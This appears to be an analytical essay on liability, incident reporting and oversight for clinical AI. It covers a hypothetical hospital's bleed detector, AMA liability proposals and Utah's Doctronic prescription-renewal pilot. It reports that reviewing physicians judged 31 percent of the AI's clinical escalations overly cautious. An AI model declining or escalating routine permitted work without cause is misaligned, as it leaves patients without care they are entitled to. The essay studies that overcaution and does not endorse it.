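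A licensing board would judge the two physicians individually. Unlike a safety review or a claim, it could examine the radiologist's other readings and restrict her practice if she missed bleeds too often. But it can't make Eastbrook repair its connection. A board that saw only the medical record might also think she had ignored a flag she never received.

An event's initial label can also be wrong in the other direction. Babic and colleagues describe a heart-scan analysis that wrongly came back negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported it to the FDA as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

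### What people are willing to disclose

Staff are more open with a safety reviewer if their words can't be used against them. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives legal privilege to material that a hospital prepares for a certified patient safety organisation, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it or use it in court. State laws give varying protection to reviews by other doctors. Neither privilege normally covers the scan, the medical record or routine system logs. The woman's lawyer could get most of the timeline, but perhaps not the emergency physician's explanation to the reviewer, though the lawyer could still question the physician under oath.

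Confidentiality is weaker than privilege, because a promise not to publish a report doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering its disclosure. Before Eastbrook sends anything to ECRI's new AI channel, its lawyers should find out whether the federal privilege covers material sent there or only material sent to ECRI's patient safety organisation. In England, the law protects what people tell HSSIB, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to a trust's own investigation.

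Device reports are public, so lawyers can search them for patterns, even though federal law generally keeps a hospital's own report out of private lawsuits unless the hospital knew it was false. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns companies that the FDA's new reporting system, which was due to replace the old device database in May, will make such searches easier. Device makers may respond by wording their reports more cautiously.

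Doctors have their own reasons to say little about errors. An insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and licensing boards consult. A defence lawyer may therefore advise the radiologist not to discuss the case until the claim is over, which can take years. Fear of colleagues and managers also discourages doctors from speaking. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* lists both unreported harm and a culture of blame among the organisation's ten main safety concerns for 2026.

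Eastbrook can reduce the conflict by separating the facts from the analysis. The timeline, the logs and the scan belong in an ordinary file that the patient, the insurer and the vendor can see. Staff interviews and opinions about causes belong in the privileged review. The hospital probably has to report the woman's injury to the maker anyway, since the late marker may have contributed to it. It should also send the times to the FDA, although the rules don't require that for an injury. If it keeps the whole investigation privileged, other hospitals could go on receiving late markers without knowing.

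## How liability, standards and routines change one another

Fear of a lawsuit can keep a radiologist quiet after an error, which limits what the hospital learns from it. Hospital routines also affect the law, because courts can come to expect a practice once enough hospitals adopt it. Professional bodies lobby over the rules that courts apply. Most of these influences are familiar from older medical technology, but several are still predictions for clinical AI.

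| Influence | Older technology | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital routines on the law | Observed with carbon dioxide monitors | Predicted |
| The law on hospital routines | Observed, but estimates of its size differ | Doctors say they worry; effects on care are predictions |
| Professional bodies on the law | Observed when courts use guidelines as evidence | Lobbying observed; its effect is uncertain |
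| The law on professional bodies | Observed in anaesthesia | Observed in the AMA's liability proposals |
| Professional bodies on hospital routines | Observed in anaesthesia | Mostly proposed |

### From common use to legal standard

In American anaesthesia in the 1980s, claims, standards and routines affected one another. Injuries under anaesthetic led to expensive claims, and a committee of anaesthetists from Harvard's teaching hospitals responded with minimum rules for monitoring patients during surgery. Eichhorn and colleagues published them in 1986 as *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the same year.

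Courts then took notice of what hospitals were doing. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), a healthy 36-year-old suffered permanent brain damage during surgery in 1987. Her lawyers argued that a carbon dioxide monitor, which the hospital had not supplied, would have shown in time that her breathing tube was in the wrong place. An appeal court in the District of Columbia upheld the verdict against the hospital. The jury had heard that at least four other teaching hospitals used the monitors and that the anaesthetists' society encouraged their use without requiring it. The hospital's head of anaesthesia had asked for them, warning that the hospital would otherwise fall below the national standard.

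A bleed detector could become part of the legal standard in the same way, and a request from Eastbrook's head of radiology could end up as evidence. But adoption is weaker evidence for AI software than it was for the monitors. Some hospitals have AI features only because a vendor switched them on in an update, so a count of users partly measures how vendors sell software. A court should give more weight to hospitals that tested a tool and decided to keep it.

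Common practice could also set expectations for how clinicians respond to a tool. If most radiology departments came to require a note on every rejected flag, a radiologist who wrote none would look careless. A hospital's own policy can have a similar effect, since courts often admit internal rules as evidence of what was reasonable. That gives hospital lawyers a reason to prefer vague policies, although staff are more likely to follow a rule that names a person and a deadline.

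The AMA is already preparing for claims over tools that doctors did not use. It says its brief on priorities for state lawmaking covers physicians' liability for the "use or non-use" of AI. Physicians can also influence which tools become standard. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley described advice from Price and colleagues that doctors should learn when a particular algorithm is suitable and how much to trust its output.

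### Extra scans, defensive notes and avoidance

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to reduce the risk of a claim. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), and 93 percent said they practised it. When those doctors described their most recent defensive act, 43 percent reported ordering a clinically unnecessary scan. Insurance premiums were rising sharply in the state at the time, so the doctors had a reason to emphasise the problem.

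Studies of what doctors do find smaller effects. Waxman and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, examined three states that had made emergency physicians liable only for gross negligence. Across 3.8 million visits by Medicare patients, the change did not reduce the use of CT or MRI in any of the three. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, studied the care of active-duty members of the US armed forces, who cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals. They estimated that this immunity reduced the intensity of inpatient care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

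Liability therefore affects care, though probably less than doctors believe. The emergency study is closer to Eastbrook's situation and suggests that scanning habits can outlast the legal risk that encouraged them. But the physicians may not have trusted the new protection, or they may have been ordering most of the scans for other reasons.

For clinical AI, the evidence is mostly about attitudes. In its comments on the White House's AI plan, the AMA wrote that concern about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt the technology. Physicians in the AMA's survey said they want clear liability rules, but the survey did not measure how many had avoided a tool or ordered a test because the rules were unclear.

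Eastbrook's detector creates a new occasion for defensive scanning, because each rejected flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use. Suppose that a third of the year's 485 false flags led to a follow-up scan ordered for legal safety. The number of extra scans would be

485 ÷ 3 ≈ 160.

That is 1.6 percent more head CTs a year. If each patient waited six hours for the second scan in an emergency bed costing $150 an hour, the waiting alone would cost about $144,000. The patients would also receive a second dose of radiation. A harmless calcium deposit would still appear on the second scan, so the tool might well flag it again.

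The one-third figure is invented, and some follow-up scans would help patients. Radiologists at Eastbrook also reject about 32 correct flags a year, and at the time they can't tell these from the false ones. If they ordered follow-up scans for a third of all 517 rejections, about 11 of the roughly 172 scans would be for patients with a real bleed. A second radiologist could instead reread the original scans for all 517 rejections in about 26 hours, at three minutes each. This would cost much less than the follow-up scans and probably make at least as good a defence in court.

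An examiner can check whether the tool has led to more follow-up scans. Eastbrook could run the software on scans from the year before it bought the tool, to find those it would have flagged. If 10 percent of the scans it would have falsely flagged were followed by a repeat scan, compared with 25 percent of those it falsely flags now, the flags probably caused the increase, provided nothing else had changed. Interviews would still be needed to distinguish legal worry from honest doubt about the scan.

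Defensive notes cost less than defensive scans but can make oversight harder. A radiologist who fears a claim may paste the same sentence into every report to show that she considered the AI result. An auditor then can't tell which of the tool's flags she thought about. The sentence also stops protecting her once someone notices that she used it for scans on which the tool had failed to run.

A doctor or hospital can also avoid the tool. In the experiments, jurors blamed a radiologist who overruled a correct flag more than one who had no AI, so a hospital could reduce that risk by not buying a detector. A hospital that keeps its tool may decide not to audit it, because a bad result could become evidence in a lawsuit. That is short-sighted, since the hospital would not learn the tool's false-flag rate, which might help its radiologists.

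### The AMA's proposals and the replies to them

The AMA's position on liability has become more ambitious. In 2023 it wanted physicians' liability for AI to be limited and to follow current legal approaches, according to HIT Consultant (2023). A resolution put to its delegates in 2024 would have assigned liability for the technology to software developers rather than to users with no control over it. The same passage would also have made physicians responsible for upholding the standard of care. These aims are compatible if the software fails in a way that no competent doctor could notice, but they conflict if the doctor could have noticed the failure.

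On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy tools. Vaidya summarises the AMA's view that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that the framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses. These clauses can make a hospital bear a loss even after a court has blamed the vendor.

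In November the association adopted a policy that asks legislators to act. As Bettelheim reported, it has four main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors if they require the use of a particular product.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
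- They should also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The argument for protecting the physician from liability is good in such a case, because the physician may have no way to check what the software used. It is weaker for a radiologist, who has the same images as the tool.

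Compulsory insurance is the least controversial demand and could be one of the most useful, because some small vendors could not pay compensation for a serious brain injury. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* already advises buyers to negotiate for it, along with indemnification, information for monitoring and the removal of disclaimers from the terms of use, and describes the current market as a buyer's market. But vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, and Eastbrook has less bargaining power than a large hospital chain. A law would give both the same minimum protection. Insurers might also ask vendors for accuracy data before setting a premium.

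The AMA's experience with the federal rule on discriminatory algorithms suggests that lobbying can make a difference. In 2022 the AMA opposed what it called a "sweeping liability proposal". The final rule requires only reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* describes the final version as much more permissive, though the association still objects to the new duties for physicians. The rule changed in the direction the AMA wanted, but that doesn't prove the association's comments caused the change.

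Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, arguing that opaque software makes flaws hard for anyone else to find. This argument is only partly convincing. A vendor can see accuracy fall across many hospitals, but Eastbrook's own staff are better placed to notice that markers arrive late on its worklist. AdvaMed, the device makers' group, has concentrated on limiting new FDA requirements, which leaves open who should compensate a patient.

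Patients' lawyers have the most to lose if physicians are shielded from liability. The American Association for Justice, their main US organisation, has long opposed laws that limit injury claims. Their strongest argument is that patients already struggle to prove that software was defective. According to the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, the parties may also blame one another or have contracts that reallocate liability.

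In the earlier example, a patient had a stroke after a radiologist accepted a false flag on a calcium deposit. A liability shield might protect the radiologist because she used the tool as intended. The maker could argue that its instructions warn of false flags and that a single false flag does not prove a defect. The patient might then receive no compensation from either, even if a competent radiologist would have recognised the calcium.

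A shield could also change how radiologists respond to flags. If it covered harm from accepting a wrong output but not from rejecting a correct one, a radiologist would be legally safer agreeing with the tool. She already has a reason to agree, because jurors seem to punish radiologists who overrule a correct flag. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting only radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the tool's output. The AMA's demand for protection when physicians use a tool "as intended" allows such a condition but does not guarantee it.

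### Blame without control

The AMA's case resembles the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even when that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers.

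One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse, and they received much of the early blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation.

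Eastbrook's late marker is a close parallel. Without the timestamps, the radiologist would appear to have ignored a warning and could take the blame for a slow connection she had neither chosen nor known about.

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) apply a related argument to doctors in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum. They point out that a physician who uses AI must also decide whether to rely on its output in each case. She may treat a disease the patient doesn't have if she trusts a wrong output, or miss a disease if she distrusts a correct one. They consider it unrealistic to expect her to judge this correctly every time, especially when even the developers can't fully explain the system. They want hospitals to provide support, such as standard procedures and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

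Feedback would be particularly useful at Eastbrook. A remote radiologist may never find out whether a flag she rejected was correct, so she may learn little from a hundred such decisions. The hospital could send her the final diagnosis for each case. Patil and colleagues argue that even experienced doctors misjudge when to trust a tool. They present no new experiment, but studies of automation bias support their view.

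Clinicians are often the last people who can prevent harm, which is a reason not to excuse them whenever an AI tool is flawed. If the law excused them, a radiologist could skim a scan and blame the software. Some physicians accept this responsibility. Medical Economics reported that one speaker at an AMA panel on AI said physicians who use the technology are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The same speaker also called for mandatory transparency from developers.

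Being last in the chain matters only if the clinician has a real chance to catch the error, which takes enough time and information, and the authority to act on what she finds. The emergency physician who sent a man home because his scan had no marker could have waited for the report, so he had a real chance to prevent the harm. The radiologist in the late-marker case had the images and remains answerable for how she read them, but not for ignoring a flag she could not see. The crumple-zone argument is therefore a good reason to examine what each person could have done, but not to excuse clinicians as a group.

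### How each reform would affect daily checking

Reformers have proposed several ways to change who pays. *Shared liability* makes each party pay for its own part in the harm, as the AMA's framework broadly would. *Enterprise liability* makes the hospital pay for negligence by anyone who provides care within it. A *safe harbour* protects a doctor or hospital from liability if they followed a specified procedure. *No-fault compensation* pays patients for certain injuries whether or not anyone was careless.

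| Reform | Likely benefit for checking | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Doctors, hospitals and vendors each have a reason to do their own part | Each keeps records mainly to blame the others |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital has a stronger reason to improve staffing, screens and testing | Individual doctors may take less care, or the hospital may impose excessive checks |
| Safe harbour | Staff know which checks the law expects | Staff complete the procedure without looking for errors |
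| No-fault compensation | Staff can report errors with less fear | Nobody pays more for checking badly, unless the scheme charges them for it |

These effects are predictions for clinical AI. Shared liability matches blame to control, but someone has to work out the shares after each injury. At Eastbrook that could mean a dispute among the radiologist, the night contractor, the hospital and the vendor, and each party would want its own records of who saw what. Investigators would benefit from better logs, but not from defensive notes or long arguments over percentages.

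Enterprise liability would make the most difference to expensive safeguards. Suppose better night staffing would cost Eastbrook $400,000 a year and prevent injuries for which courts would award $600,000. If Eastbrook had to pay the full awards, it would save a net $200,000 by hiring the staff. If it paid only 40 percent of them, it would save $240,000 in awards, less than the staff would cost. The second reading of rejected flags costs so little that the hospital should pay for it under either rule.

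The incentive would be weaker in practice than in this calculation, because most injured patients never make a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital care in New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. A hospital would therefore escape most of the cost even if it were liable for everyone's negligence. Its insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging less to hospitals that audit their tools and show that staff act on the results.

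A safe harbour could correct the incentive to avoid audits if it protected only hospitals that had measured their AI tool's performance and acted on bad results. Its value would depend on the procedure legislators chose. A rule requiring radiologists to record a time-stamped reading before seeing the AI's marker would encourage independent judgement. If the rule only required them to tick a box marked "AI output reviewed", it would encourage them to click without checking. Professional bodies could help write the procedure. The AMA already wants specialty societies to use their expertise to ensure that AI is clinically validated, according to a policy quoted in a 2026 AMA resolution.

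Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, reviewed closed malpractice claims in Oregon and found that a safe harbour for doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have changed the outcome of very few. Its main benefit might come from persuading doctors to follow the guidelines. For AI, persuading doctors to carry out the specified checks would be enough to justify a safe harbour if those checks caught errors.

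No-fault compensation would do the most to encourage openness. New Zealand pays for treatment injuries through a public scheme and generally bars patients from suing for compensation, although doctors can still face discipline. Under a similar scheme, Eastbrook's emergency physician would have less reason to keep quiet about why she let the nurse give the blood thinner. The scheme would also cover the calcium-deposit case, because the patient could receive money without proving that the radiologist was careless or the software defective.

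But compensation alone would not repair Eastbrook's connection or make anyone look for other late markers. A scheme could keep some pressure on hospitals by charging more to those with many avoidable injuries, but a small hospital's injury figures would depend heavily on chance. It would be better to base the charge partly on whether the hospital investigates its errors and fixes the problems it finds.

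## Overseeing tools that act without a clinician checking each case

At Eastbrook a radiologist reads every scan, so a court, a licensing board or a safety reviewer can always examine a person's decision. Some newer tools complete a task without a clinician checking the result. When such a tool makes an error, nobody can ask whether a competent clinician would have accepted the output, because no clinician saw it. Instead, people decided beforehand which patients the tool could handle, how many of its cases to review and what would make it stop.

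This also weakens the makers' learned intermediary defence, because no physician stands between the maker and the patient.

When no clinician checks each case, oversight depends on limits on what the tool may do, alarms that pass a case to a person, reviews of a sample of finished cases, and the power to switch the tool off. Utah is trying all four on prescription renewals.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

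Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, has also handled prescription renewals for people in Utah since January 2026, at $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health, and can then send the renewal to a pharmacy.

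State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah allowed a limited test of the software without licensing it, using a 2024 law that lets a new state office for AI policy and the agency that regulates a field jointly set rules aside for such tests. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The first term was 12 months, and the office can end the test at any time for any reason.

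The software can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. These drugs include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the patient seems to be getting worse. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

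| Phase | Renewals | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 in each group of medicines | Every case, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The original agreement counted the first 250 patients across all drugs. The state later required 250 renewals within each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change is an improvement because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would not show whether blood thinners can be renewed safely.

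### Who answers for a bad renewal

The office says that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, so that an accountable practitioner stands behind it. But in the agreement, the licensing division also promises not to discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber and dealt with neither the patient nor another provider. That makes the physician much less accountable than the office suggests, because the state has largely given up licence discipline, although an injured patient could still sue.

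Companies in Utah's tests must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and Doctronic has bought a policy. But in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one medicine every month would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200.

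The office proposed removing these terms for renewals, and it now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But an August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, still described terms that capped damages, denied the relationship and required individual arbitration. They may have used an older version. Anyone examining such a service should read the current terms alongside the insurance policy, since the policy is of little use to a patient who has given up most of the claim by accepting the terms.

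### Results so far

About three months into the test, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

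Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal.

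The company has quoted the 97 percent publicly, but 91 percent is the fairer figure. The second physician saw only the disagreements, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, they could all agree on an unsafe renewal.

The AI declined the other 28 percent. Reviewing physicians called 31 percent of its clinical escalations overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might suit many patients, but the tuned version would need its own test, because the agreement rates were measured on the earlier version.

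Journalists later obtained figures for January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and that reviewers flagged 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If they reviewed every completed renewal, they flagged more than 2 percent of them. The state is having ten volunteer clinicians check the company's results.

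With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from renewals that a physician checked before they went to a pharmacy, although the test is meant to find out whether the tool can work without that check.

### What the software cannot see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the test's immediate suspension on 20 April. The 11 of its 14 members who signed the letter complained that the board had learned of the test only after it was live, and argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. Public Citizen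 (2026), a consumer group, backed the board in May. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The patient may not know about the ulcer. More generally, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

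The state's best answer is that ordinary renewals are often no more thorough. In its memorandum, it notes that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records, and that a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine can also come to harm. But the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that past records matter most in long-term illness. It also has no good national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so nobody can yet say whether the software is better or worse than the practice it would replace.

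The office decided to encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but not to require either. One of its reasons was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant, according to the memorandum itself. For three drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These limits are sensible, and by proposing them the office in effect concedes that the software needs information a conversation can't supply. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

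### How much a sample can reveal

In the third phase, most renewals would reach patients without any physician seeing them, and reviewers would check a sample. Suppose that a proportion *p* of renewals contain a serious error. The chance that one randomly chosen renewal is free of serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, a reviewer needs this second figure to be no more than 5 percent, which means

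n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

At an error rate of 1 percent, the answer is 299 cases. At 0.1 percent it is 2,995, about ten times as many.

| True rate of serious errors | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that 299 cases show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 97% |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 299 cases can reasonably conclude that the error rate is probably below 1 percent, but not that it is zero or even low enough. If the rate were 0.1 percent, three in four samples of that size would also contain no errors, but a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 100 serious errors.

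Utah's first phase has the same limitation. If physicians found no serious errors in a group's first 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. Another 1,000 clean cases would lower that to about 0.24 percent. The third phase would add very little at the present volume. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed in nine months, or at most 67 a month, so a 10 percent sample would give reviewers six or seven cases a month. They would need almost four years to reach 299. The volume would presumably grow once the tool worked alone, but requiring a minimum number of cases would be safer than requiring a percentage.

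The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 percent and reviewers caught only one in four, as in Ratwani's simulations with AI-drafted messages, they would need to check 1,197 cases, not 299, to have the same chance of finding one. A reviewer who looks at the AI's own summary will catch fewer errors than one who has the patient's full record.

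Random samples are also poor at finding errors concentrated in a small group of cases. If blood thinners made up 2 percent of renewals, a sample of 299 would contain about six of them. Reviewers should therefore sample the riskiest drugs more heavily. They should also restart the count after each major software update, and add cases flagged by other events, such as a complaint, a pharmacist's query or a hospital admission soon after a renewal. These extra cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, but they are the most likely to contain a serious error.

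Checking a random sample of cases can measure how often a diagnostic tool fails, but it protects only the patients in the sample. Suppose Eastbrook stopped having radiologists read every scan the tool left unmarked and had them check a random 10 percent instead. There are about 770 such scans a month, of which two or three contain a bleed. The monthly sample of 77 would include at least one of those bleeds only about 22 percent of the time. In most months the audit would find no missed bleeds, even though patients with bleeds had been sent home.

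### Alarms and the power to stop

Utah's newer tests have firmer rules. One lets software from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other topical treatments. Two independent physicians must approve each of its first prescriptions. Before review can move to after prescriptions are issued, the software must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have made it stop. After that, reviewers check at least 10 percent of cases a month. The company must report any critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours, which automatically pauses independent operation and brings back full physician review.

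That last rule is better than a general power to cancel, because nobody has to decide under pressure whether an event is bad enough. But it works only if the vendor learns of the injury. A patient who bleeds after an unsafe renewal will go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that software renewed the drug. A hospital or regulator that wants the rule to work should arrange to receive reports of injuries from someone other than the vendor.

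Overseers also need a plan for a tool's patients before they stop it. If thousands of people depended on automated prescription renewals, switching the service off on a Friday could leave some of them without medicine by Monday. An overseer with no substitute ready will be slow to stop the tool.

### The dispute over agents in hospitals

Hospitals face a wider version of this problem with AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, such as reading a report, ordering a test and messaging the patient. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reported in October that Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, sees a "standoff" between health systems and the laboratories that build the most advanced models. They disagree about who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. Anderson said the provider is currently liable in most states. Hospitals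 also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' data.

In practice, the laboratory that develops an agent and the hospital that uses it each control part of its operation. Suppose Eastbrook let an agent read radiology reports and book the follow-up scans they recommend. The laboratory would decide how the model behaves and when to update it, and the hospital would decide which records the agent could open and what it could order. If an update made the agent overlook one kind of recommendation, only the laboratory could have prevented the change, but the hospital would be better placed to notice the missing appointments.

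Eastbrook could reduce the risk before the standoff ends. It could give the agent its own login, let it book scans but not cancel them, set a daily maximum, and name someone on every shift who can revoke the login. It could also have separate, simpler software match each recommendation in the reports to a booking. Unlike sampling, this would check every case for one important error, and a clinician would need to look only at the mismatches.

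Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept a share of liability. It is a weak sign, because Utah requires companies in its tests to insure themselves in some way. Consistent with its broader liability proposals, the AMA would hold accountable whoever is best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. For an agent, that could be the laboratory for some errors and the hospital for others, so the contract should state who controls each permission and update.

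### Whether software should hold a licence

In October 2026 the AMA issued its governance framework for agentic AI, which Gleeson reported on the 16th. Such a framework presupposes that physicians and hospitals will use agents. The following month the association set a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA says this policy clearly separates AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.

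Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states, by contrast, have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Its health policy director told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Physicians do have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but that doesn't address Smith's point about ulcers.

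A better argument for a licence is that Utah's waivers cover one company at a time, and each state can set different terms. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the situation to American medicine in the early 20th century, before the profession agreed on national standards for training and licensing. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks the software should first have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He also thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The main published study of Doctronic's technology, by the company's scientists, compared diagnoses in 500 telehealth cases, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

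Licensing could require tools to pass a common test, put approved tools on a public register and give one body the power to suspend them. Suspending a tool would be more effective than suspending a doctor, because it would stop every copy of the software at once.

The comparison with doctors fails in other ways. A medical licence covers a wide range of work because a doctor's training is broad and she can recognise when a case is beyond her. Testing software on prescription refills supports using it only for refills. An update can change the software overnight. The threat of losing a licence influences a doctor partly because she could lose her career, and software has no career to lose. If the software held the licence, the company might find it easier to argue that the software was responsible for errors.

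Certifying the software for a single task would keep most of the advantages without requiring a claim that it is a physician. The certificate would name the version, the permitted drugs and patients, the minimum number of cases to review, and an insured company responsible for errors. A federal certificate would be the most consistent, but the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot and has indicated a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

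The AMA's policy doesn't settle these questions, because states issue the licences. Even a ban on licensing AI might not have stopped Utah, which let the software prescribe by agreeing not to enforce the licensing rules.

### When patients bring a chatbot's advice

Most AI advice about medicines involves no prescription and no agreement with a state. By the time Doctronic applied to Utah, its general chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats, which were free and anonymous by default. Its agreement with the state covers only prescription renewals. If the chatbot told someone to halve a dose or stop a drug, the conversation would not be in the sample Utah reviews, and the patient's doctor would have no record of it.

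In June 2026 Etkin and Joralemon discussed what clinicians may have to ask patients once chatbots give prescribing advice. The usual question, "What medicines do you take?", may not be enough. A patient on a blood thinner could answer it correctly without mentioning that a chatbot had suggested ibuprofen for her headaches, and ibuprofen would raise her risk of bleeding. Eastbrook's emergency physicians could ask whether anyone, or any app, has advised her to start, stop or change a medicine, whether she followed the advice, and who last renewed her prescription. Her answer to the last question may be the quickest way to learn that no doctor has examined her for months, because Utah's agreement exempts Doctronic's software from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

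Asking takes a few seconds, but it shifts work to the clinician. If the question became routine, a physician who didn't ask it might look careless after a patient bled, even though she had no part in the chatbot's advice. A hospital that wants staff to ask should put the question on the admission form and add a field for the answer to the patient's record, where a pharmacist can act on it.
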